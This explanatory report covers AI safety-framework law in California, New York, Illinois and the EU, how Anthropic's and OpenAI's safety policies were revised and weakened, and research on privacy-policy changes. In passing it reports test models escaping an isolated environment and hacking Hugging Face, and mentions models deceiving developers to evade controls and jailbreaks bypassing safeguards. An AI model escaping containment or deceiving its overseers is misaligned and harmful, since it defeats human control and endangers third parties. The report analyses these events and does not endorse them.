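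Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. The policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but Anthropic addresses those that exceed or differ from it in separate documents. According to a footnote, the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as existential threats, while Anthropic addresses SB 53's numerical definition in "separate compliance frameworks". Anyone who caught Anthropic breaking an RSP commitment would therefore need to find the same commitment in the compliance documents before alleging a violation of its SB 53 framework.

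OpenAI's equivalent is its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who consider OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a major loss for the public, compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and called it "watered-down". By its account:

- The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches "Critical" capability in certain fields, and the newer document does not.
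- The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluations and stress tests of safeguards. Under the newer document, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers models it releases. SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use, so OpenAI could not have dropped the subject altogether.

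The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, so OpenAI has not withdrawn these promises, but it has put them where the attorney general would find them harder to enforce. This is consistent with OpenAI's stated purpose for each document. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns a period before the newer document existed.

A voluntary policy can still create some liability under SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk applies wherever the company makes them. If a large developer writes in a voluntary policy that it tests every model for biological risks, but it does not, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the statement. A promise about future models may be harder to enforce than a statement of present fact, because the promise could have been sincere when the company made it.

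### The objection that companies can set a low bar

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) presented this as flexibility that lets companies fill in the requirements as they establish best practices. But it also lets a company comply by promising very little. A legal duty to keep promises may make this worse by giving company lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". The gap between OpenAI's two documents is what one would expect if this were happening, although it doesn't show why OpenAI chose the weaker wording.

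Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law also has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's own suspicions. Even if a company's framework were strict, the attorney general might not learn that the company had broken it.

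The main reply, *Trust but Verify*, was published on November 10, 2026, by a team that included Ziosi (2026) and was led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. *Trust but Verify* argued that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about risks and safeguards, which legislators can use to write better laws. The team accepted that SB 53 should not be the last step and wanted California to do more to evaluate AI systems and collect information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including one now at Anthropic, an adviser at OpenAI, and another contributor at the California office that receives incident reports.

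The reply is a reasonable defence of leaving the details open in a first law, but it depends on the law producing evidence. The law did poorly on that measure in the largest incident of its first year. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

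That is plausible because the statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Much of the public evidence about the hack came from Hugging Face's disclosure and from reports that OpenAI published voluntarily. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the hack, he relied on the state's law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

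The incident led to proposals for stronger rules. In August OpenAI called for an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. On November 18 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further. The state, instead of each company, would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations reflect much of the objection that the current bar is too low, but they are not yet law.

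### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The other laws differ most in who checks whether a company is following its framework. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rules | When they apply | What a company must do when it changes its framework | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | The attorney general, with no routine inspection |
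| RAISE Act, New York | From January 1, 2027 | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | A state office, with help from a university centre |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Publish material updates within 30 days | Independent auditors, every year |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, EU | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Add a changelog, version number and date, and give the regulator access | The European Commission's AI Office |

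New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantially revised version in March 2026. The revision brought the act closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Like SB 53, the act requires a large developer to follow its published framework and creates no private right of action, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

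New York has also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with the office by January 1, 2027. It can also make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks companies submit. The office may therefore notice a vague or weakened framework without waiting for a tip. How much that helps will depend on what the office can do about a framework that is complete but weak.

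Illinois has the strongest verification requirement. Under a law signed in July 2026, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer is complying with its framework. The company will publish a redacted summary, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full report, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audit and framework duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but a ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or framework compliance starts a year earlier.

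An audit would probably catch the hypothetical company that released its model before changing the 20% limit. It might pass the one that changed the limit first, because the auditor checks a company's conduct against its own rules. The Illinois law therefore does much more to verify compliance than to prevent companies from setting weak rules. A federal statute could override all three state laws, but Mondaq considered such a statute unlikely in the near term.

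The European rules cover more models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must then assess and reduce that risk. A company can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate it another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

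That chapter has more detailed rules about revisions than the American laws. A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the framework changed. It must give the AI Office, which supervises these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The company must assess whether the framework is still adequate every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its adherence to it has seriously weakened. It must also keep the framework at least "state of the art", which gives a regulator grounds to object when a company openly lowers a limit. SB 53 does not provide those grounds.

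The Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the company can share the full changelog with the AI Office alone. California requires less detail, but companies must post the new text and the justification on a public website. Penalties can also be much larger in Europe. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

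### OpenAI's agreement with California

All of these laws still let a company rewrite its own framework. OpenAI gave up some of that freedom in October 2025, when it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit parent. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. He agreed not to in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), relying on a list of representations by OpenAI.

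On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to certain other changes, including a change of control or a new mission for the corporation. A notice that lacks material facts does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense.

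The memorandum names the Superior Court in San Francisco for resolving disputes and ends only if both parties agree in writing. By contrast, a company can amend its SB 53 framework without anyone else's consent and has up to 30 days afterward to explain the change.

The memorandum still leaves OpenAI considerable freedom. It requires notice, which gives the attorney general time to object, but it does not give him a veto. It mostly sets out who makes safety decisions and whose interests they may consider. It specifies no tests, thresholds or safeguards, so OpenAI could weaken its Preparedness Framework without amending the memorandum. The nonprofit also controls the corporation only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up, although that would presumably trigger the notice requirement. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

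Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, obtained similar commitments, which gives a second state official a basis for holding OpenAI to them. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The department issued a Statement of No Objection on the condition that the nonprofit keep control, the safety committee keep its power to halt releases and OpenAI give advance notice of significant governance changes.

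In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a point-by-point review of how OpenAI was keeping these agreements. It assessed 20 commitments and did not declare any of them definitely broken:

| Rating | Number of commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or deadline not yet reached | 3 |

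The eight "presumed" ratings cover commitments that outsiders could not verify, such as whether OpenAI's leaders were meeting the attorney general as often as they had agreed to, or whether the safety committee still had its contractual right to approve decisions. The best evidence that the committee uses its powers came from a separate lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

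The commitments that the review rated potentially noncompliant include the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. It cited the Hugging Face hack, including a June 27 decision that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation after staff had linked it to suspicious activity. This is good evidence of poor judgement but weak evidence of a breach, because directors can make a bad decision, or never hear of one, without putting shareholders first. The advocates acknowledged that they did not know whether the safety committee was involved. Their concern that the nonprofit has no dedicated staff to oversee the corporation is easier to check, because OpenAI could publish the names or number of such staff.

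OpenAI had until late October, after the review appeared, to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board and to publish its first annual report on progress towards its mission. By September it had added two directors, but each sat on both boards. If OpenAI missed the deadline for either commitment, the attorney general could take the dispute to the San Francisco court, but the memorandum gives users no right to do so.

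## Comparing versions of AI safety policies

OpenAI, like every other developer, can rewrite its safety framework, even though it cannot end its memorandum with California on its own. After a rewrite, regulators and watchdogs generally have to judge the company's conduct by the new text, and they can object to the change only if someone notices it.

### How to compare two versions

The first step is to save the old text. A useful copy includes the date, the footnotes, the appendices and any changelog, because companies often put the limits of a promise there. A copy held by an outsider, such as the Internet Archive, is better evidence than one on the company's website, which the company can replace.

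The next step is to make a redline, which any word processor can do. A redline is usually enough for a lightly edited policy, but it works badly for a rewrite, because the software marks nearly every line and shows a paragraph that has only moved as both deleted and new. For a rewrite, it is better to list the old commitments one by one, noting who must do what, when the duty applies and any exceptions, and then look for each one in the new version. Any commitment without a match has been deleted, even if the company calls the new version a clarification.

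The reader can then classify each change as stricter, looser, clearer or unclear. A change is looser if the new text allows something the old one forbade, and stricter if it forbids something the old one allowed. A change that only removes an ambiguity is clearer. A change is unclear when its effect depends on something outsiders don't know, such as how the company measures a threshold. A looser rule isn't always worse, since the old one may have been unworkable.

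Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a convenient example because it ends with a list of five changes from the previous version. Most of the changes concern risk reports, Anthropic's periodic assessments of the dangers from its models.

| Change in version 3.4 | Class | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold for automated AI research does not count as met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes | Unclear | Anthropic says this reflects its original intent, but some readers could have read the earlier definition more broadly |
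| At least 200 employees receive the fully unredacted risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Anthropic may now withhold some details from most of its staff |
| A risk report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Looser | Events in the last month can wait for the next report |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions in the public version | Stricter | Silent redaction is now a breach, although Anthropic's previous report already met this standard |
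| Several outside reviewers may each read different parts of a report | Clearer, perhaps looser | It is looser if the earlier text required one reviewer to read everything |

Anthropic gives sensible reasons for the looser changes. It expects reports with an earlier cut-off date to be more thorough, and it wants to limit some very sensitive information to fewer people as the company grows. However, it leaves readers to work out whether each change loosens or tightens the policy.

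### Five forms of weakening

Deletions are the easiest changes to recognise. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it published new principles that omit the list and refer more generally to human oversight, due diligence and international law. They might allow an AI system for aiming missiles, which the 2018 principles ruled out. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Google left its 2018 announcement online, so journalists could compare the two versions, and they reported the missing pledge the same day.

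A company can also keep a rule and add an exception. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is valuable because it makes a secret adjustment a breach of the policy. Even so, the exception makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

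Raising a threshold keeps a duty but postpones it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one threshold was a model that could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case, and kept only a higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had meanwhile done some of the analysis anyway, in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

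A commitment can also turn into a goal or a recommendation. For a model able to accelerate AI development dramatically, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that version 3.0 includes this level of security only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. This kind of weakening is easy to miss when skimming because the standard appears in both versions.

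Finally, a company can change a commitment and leave the change out of its log. OpenAI published a list of changes with its April 2025 framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this change off the list. If Adler is right, readers who trusted the list were worse off than if OpenAI had published none, because it gave them a reason not to compare the two versions themselves.

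### Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) more often than most companies have revised their safety policies, and has documented the revisions unusually well. The policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stronger as models become more capable.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes | Direction |
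| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | New threshold for AI research; less frequent and less prescriptive testing | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Pause commitment removed; risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals added | Mixed, but looser on the central promise |
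| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Research threshold redefined; freedom to pause stated explicitly | Mostly clearer |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons revised | Unclear from the log |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | The five changes classified above | Mixed |

As of the May 2026 update, Anthropic's public page on the policy has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the largest changes.

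Version 2.0 followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken the letter of version 1.0 in four small ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded to three of the four by changing or clarifying the rule. It extended the deadline to six months, and it used more general wording in place of a requirement to show a specific safety margin between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for disclosing failures that outsiders could not have found. But a company that habitually changes rules after missing them can excuse almost any failure. Anthropic seems to recognise this danger, since it now says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

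Version 2.0 also made the whole policy more conditional on what other developers did. Williams and Freund traced the history of a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in response to other developers. In 2023 Anthropic could do this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. None of the eleven headings in the version 2.0 changelog mentions the wider exception. Anthropic described the list as "the most notable changes", not as a complete record, but the wider exception proved to be one of the most important changes in the document.

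Version 2.1 shows the value of reading more than one log. On its web page, Anthropic described the revision as "minor updates" and listed three. The last was a new general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the changelog inside the policy document, Anthropic described this commitment as replacing an earlier promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. For instance, it would have had to settle what counted as level 4 before it had a level 3 model. Anthropic wrote that it "decided not to maintain" this promise because it added unnecessary complexity and thresholds do not come in neat levels.

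That may be right, but the old promise stopped Anthropic from choosing a test after seeing how its models were likely to perform. The changelog showed that Anthropic had replaced a specific commitment with a vaguer one, but someone who read only the web page would have seen a commitment added.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote to reduce the range of people the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees working under pressure from a foreign government. Now it did not cover any sophisticated insiders or any state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting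 around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of theft anyway.

The web page and the changelog both describe this change accurately, although Anthropic called it a "minor revision". But Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. The timing does not prove that the company's security would have failed the earlier test, and no outsider has the information to check.

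The largest revision, version 3.0, has one of the shortest entries in the changelog. Anthropic calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" there and links to a blog post for the details. Up to version 2.2, Anthropic had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with all mention of cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been monitoring without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these omissions.

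In exchange, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. It also promised to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals with target dates. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

The later versions mostly repaired or extended version 3.0. Version 3.2 gave new powers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust can now require an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. But the reviews can be private, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support.

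Version 3.4 then reduced to 200 the number of employees guaranteed to see an unredacted report. This matters because Anthropic relies on its staff to object if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred may well be enough for that, but the policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses them.

Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November 2026. Anthropic was then considering another update to keep humans in control of how its models are developed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

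### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic justified dropping the pause commitment mainly by arguing that a single company cannot keep the overall risk from AI low. If it paused development to build safeguards while its rivals went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

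Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no rival is close to one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at or near that level can make such an argument, it will at least match their safeguards, and delay if necessary. Neither promise requires a delay when a rival is close but cannot make such an argument. That situation is probably the most likely, and it is the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

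Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it publicly. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Williams and Freund add that Karnofsky stressed how much work the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, and argued that the highest level on a widely used security scale from the research organisation RAND was not currently achievable. He also thought sufficient regulation was not "looking likely".

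Another argument for the rewrite is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to keep finding that its models had not crossed a threshold, since declaring that one had could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a realistic worry because the company admitted in its February remarks about Opus 4.6 that its judgement had become more subjective than it would like. But the same remarks fit a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic removed a threshold because it was about to reach it. The public record does not show which consideration mattered more.

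Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it acted against the pledge, but argues that it still broke promises on which people had based important decisions. He thinks this will make it harder for people to trust Anthropic, and for AI companies and governments to trust one another. At least one person who had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees remembered them saying that the company would revise it as it learned more, but not that the policy depended on other companies adopting something similar.

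An essay by Anthropic's chief executive gives the objection some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He does not mention the pause commitment, but it was one of the best known of those practices.

Anthropic can correctly reply that the exception was always in the text, but a footnote is a poor place for a condition that governs the entire policy. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and had failed to correct it. The FTC would not let an advertiser rely on small print to correct a misleading headline. The fairest conclusion is that Anthropic used a process it had always reserved the right to use, but had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was.

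Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first, but more positively as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a motive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why, which they thought was the best option.

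This is a good defence of removing a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep, but a weaker defence of replacing it with so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Neither measure would let a reckless competitor take the lead, so the collective-action argument doesn't justify omitting them. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the risk reports.

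In a second article under the same title, Mowshowitz called the new RSP "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cited the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thought voluntary self-governance would have largely failed if Anthropic did not follow its own recommendations for the industry while it was ahead.

Another criticism has lost some force. Williams and Freund argued in March that a company that sees the problem as collective should push harder for regulation. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

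### The threshold and the training delay of November 2026

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026, that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic said it based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

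Under version 2.2, a model able to accelerate AI progress in roughly this way would have required, at a minimum, security against state-level thieves. Version 3.4 is less demanding. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic must fund ambitious security research, log and monitor its critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically and improve its own search for jailbreaks. It must also publish its progress, subject to outside review. Version 3.4 only recommends the stronger security standard. The announcement does support the argument about incentives, because Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold met once the resulting requirements were less demanding.

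On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment with its developers' aims. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

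Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

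Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Its October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Anthropic released two new models on November 9, so the delay did not interrupt the products it was selling. But Tech Trenches accepts that the prospectus also makes the delay more credible, because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors.

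The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a pledge that obliges it to, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it needed a year-long delay or if a competitor were about to overtake it. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not "pace the frontier" unless the rest of the industry did too, and the company has now gone somewhat further than that. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

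The delay also can't replace the old commitment as a standard, because no published text required it. Anthropic would have broken no promise by starting in November as planned. Version 3.1 had stated explicitly that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which gives outsiders nothing to enforce.

### What a revision log can and cannot show

A good log shows which promise applied on a given day, when it changed and what reason the company gave. Anthropic now requires itself to publish a new version of the RSP no later than the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 allows 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which readers can compare with the changelog.

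Logs can cover goals as well as commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording and target date of each goal that the company completes or substantially modifies. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by January 1, 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on October 6. Because the February wording is still there, readers can check whether Anthropic met the original goal or an easier one, though Anthropic itself judges the result.

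A log is much less useful when a company announces changes piecemeal, as OpenAI did between August and November 2026, during the reported revision of its Preparedness Framework. The public can learn something about OpenAI's practices from its announcements about Astra and safety cases, but not which sentences of the framework changed or when. To work that out, a reader would have to find dated copies of the framework and match each announcement to a clause.

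A record of changes to a policy also may not show how the company applies it. When Anthropic decided in November that it had met its research threshold, the wording of the RSP stayed the same. Zinner found the decision in an amended prospectus but no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. He traced it by comparing three versions of one paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it removed a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold and added that, based on its expectations, it had met the threshold. Zinner could make this comparison because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, keeps each filing publicly available. There is no equivalent archive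 in which companies must file their safety frameworks.

A company can also depart from its policy without changing the text. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Until April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' conversations, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its safety policy took effect during those eleven months, and comparing them with version 2.2 would not have revealed the gap. The public learned of it from Anthropic's August risk report, which the company publishes under a requirement added in version 3.0.

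## Comparing versions of privacy policies, and whether users notice

One person can compare a dozen companies' safety frameworks by hand, but there are hundreds of thousands of privacy policies, so researchers studying changes to them have mostly used software to collect and compare them. Changes to the texts are fairly easy to track, but there is much less evidence that the people whose data the policies cover notice them.

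### Twenty years of website policies

For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), Amos, Acar and colleagues collected 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites. They started with sites that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019, and looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated web pages. For each half-year, their program loaded one copy of a site's home page, followed any link that looked like a link to a privacy policy, and saved the linked page. A second program filtered out pages that did not appear to be policies. In the team's tests, 98% of the pages it kept were policies, and it kept 93% of the policies it was given.

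The median policy roughly doubled in length over two decades, to 1,522 words in 2019. Its reading level rose from US school grade 11.9 to 13.2, about the level of a first-year college student. A policy counted as updated only if it was no more than 95% similar to the previous copy. By that measure, updates jumped in the first half of 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Policies that used the regulation's vocabulary had grown by an average of 136 lines, compared with 15 for the rest, which is good evidence that the law caused much of the rewriting.

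The 95% rule is good at finding rewrites, but it misses small edits that can matter a great deal. Changing one "will" to "may" in a 1,500-word policy leaves the two versions more than 99% similar. The collection also has few copies per site. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023), a later analysis of the same collection, counted an average of 8.4 and a median of six. If a site loosened a rule in May and restored it in August, the collection might not show the change.

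Amos and colleagues also compared the policies with other researchers' measurements of what websites do. Only 25.8% of the policies from 2019 mentioned web beacons (tiny hidden images that track visitors) or related terms, but an earlier study had found beacons on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites. The samples differ, and some sites leave the details to a linked policy from the company that runs the tracker, but these factors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. A researcher could therefore track every edit to these policies and still not know that most of the sites used beacons.

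*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) tracked website policies up to 2021 and found that they became harder to read, particularly around when new privacy rules were introduced. Laws that require companies to disclose more may therefore have made it harder for users to find the part that concerns them.

### What AI companies edit

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied a finer method to AI companies in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They gathered 74 versions of nine companies' main privacy policies, up to August 2025. For Google and Meta, whose main policies cover much more than AI, they used AI-specific documents instead. OpenAI had the most versions, with 22 between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months.

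Their software split each version into sentences and ignored the unchanged ones. It then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one, recording a modification if the pair scored above 0.5 for similarity and a deletion otherwise. It counted leftover new sentences as additions. Two of the researchers sorted the resulting 3,463 edits by subject, agreeing on 92.8% of them before they discussed the rest.

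Most of the edits were additions, and the largest share concerned what data the companies collect and how they use it. But the method also caught small changes that the 95% rule would have missed:

- Mistral, a French AI company, had written that it used "best practices" to filter data, and later changed this to "good practices". In May 2025 it deleted a sentence about making "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training on it.
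- OpenAI removed the word "may" from a sentence about aggregating data in its European policy, which made the sentence firmer, and later put it back.
- OpenAI tightened another sentence by adding that it stores personal information "only" in certain circumstances.

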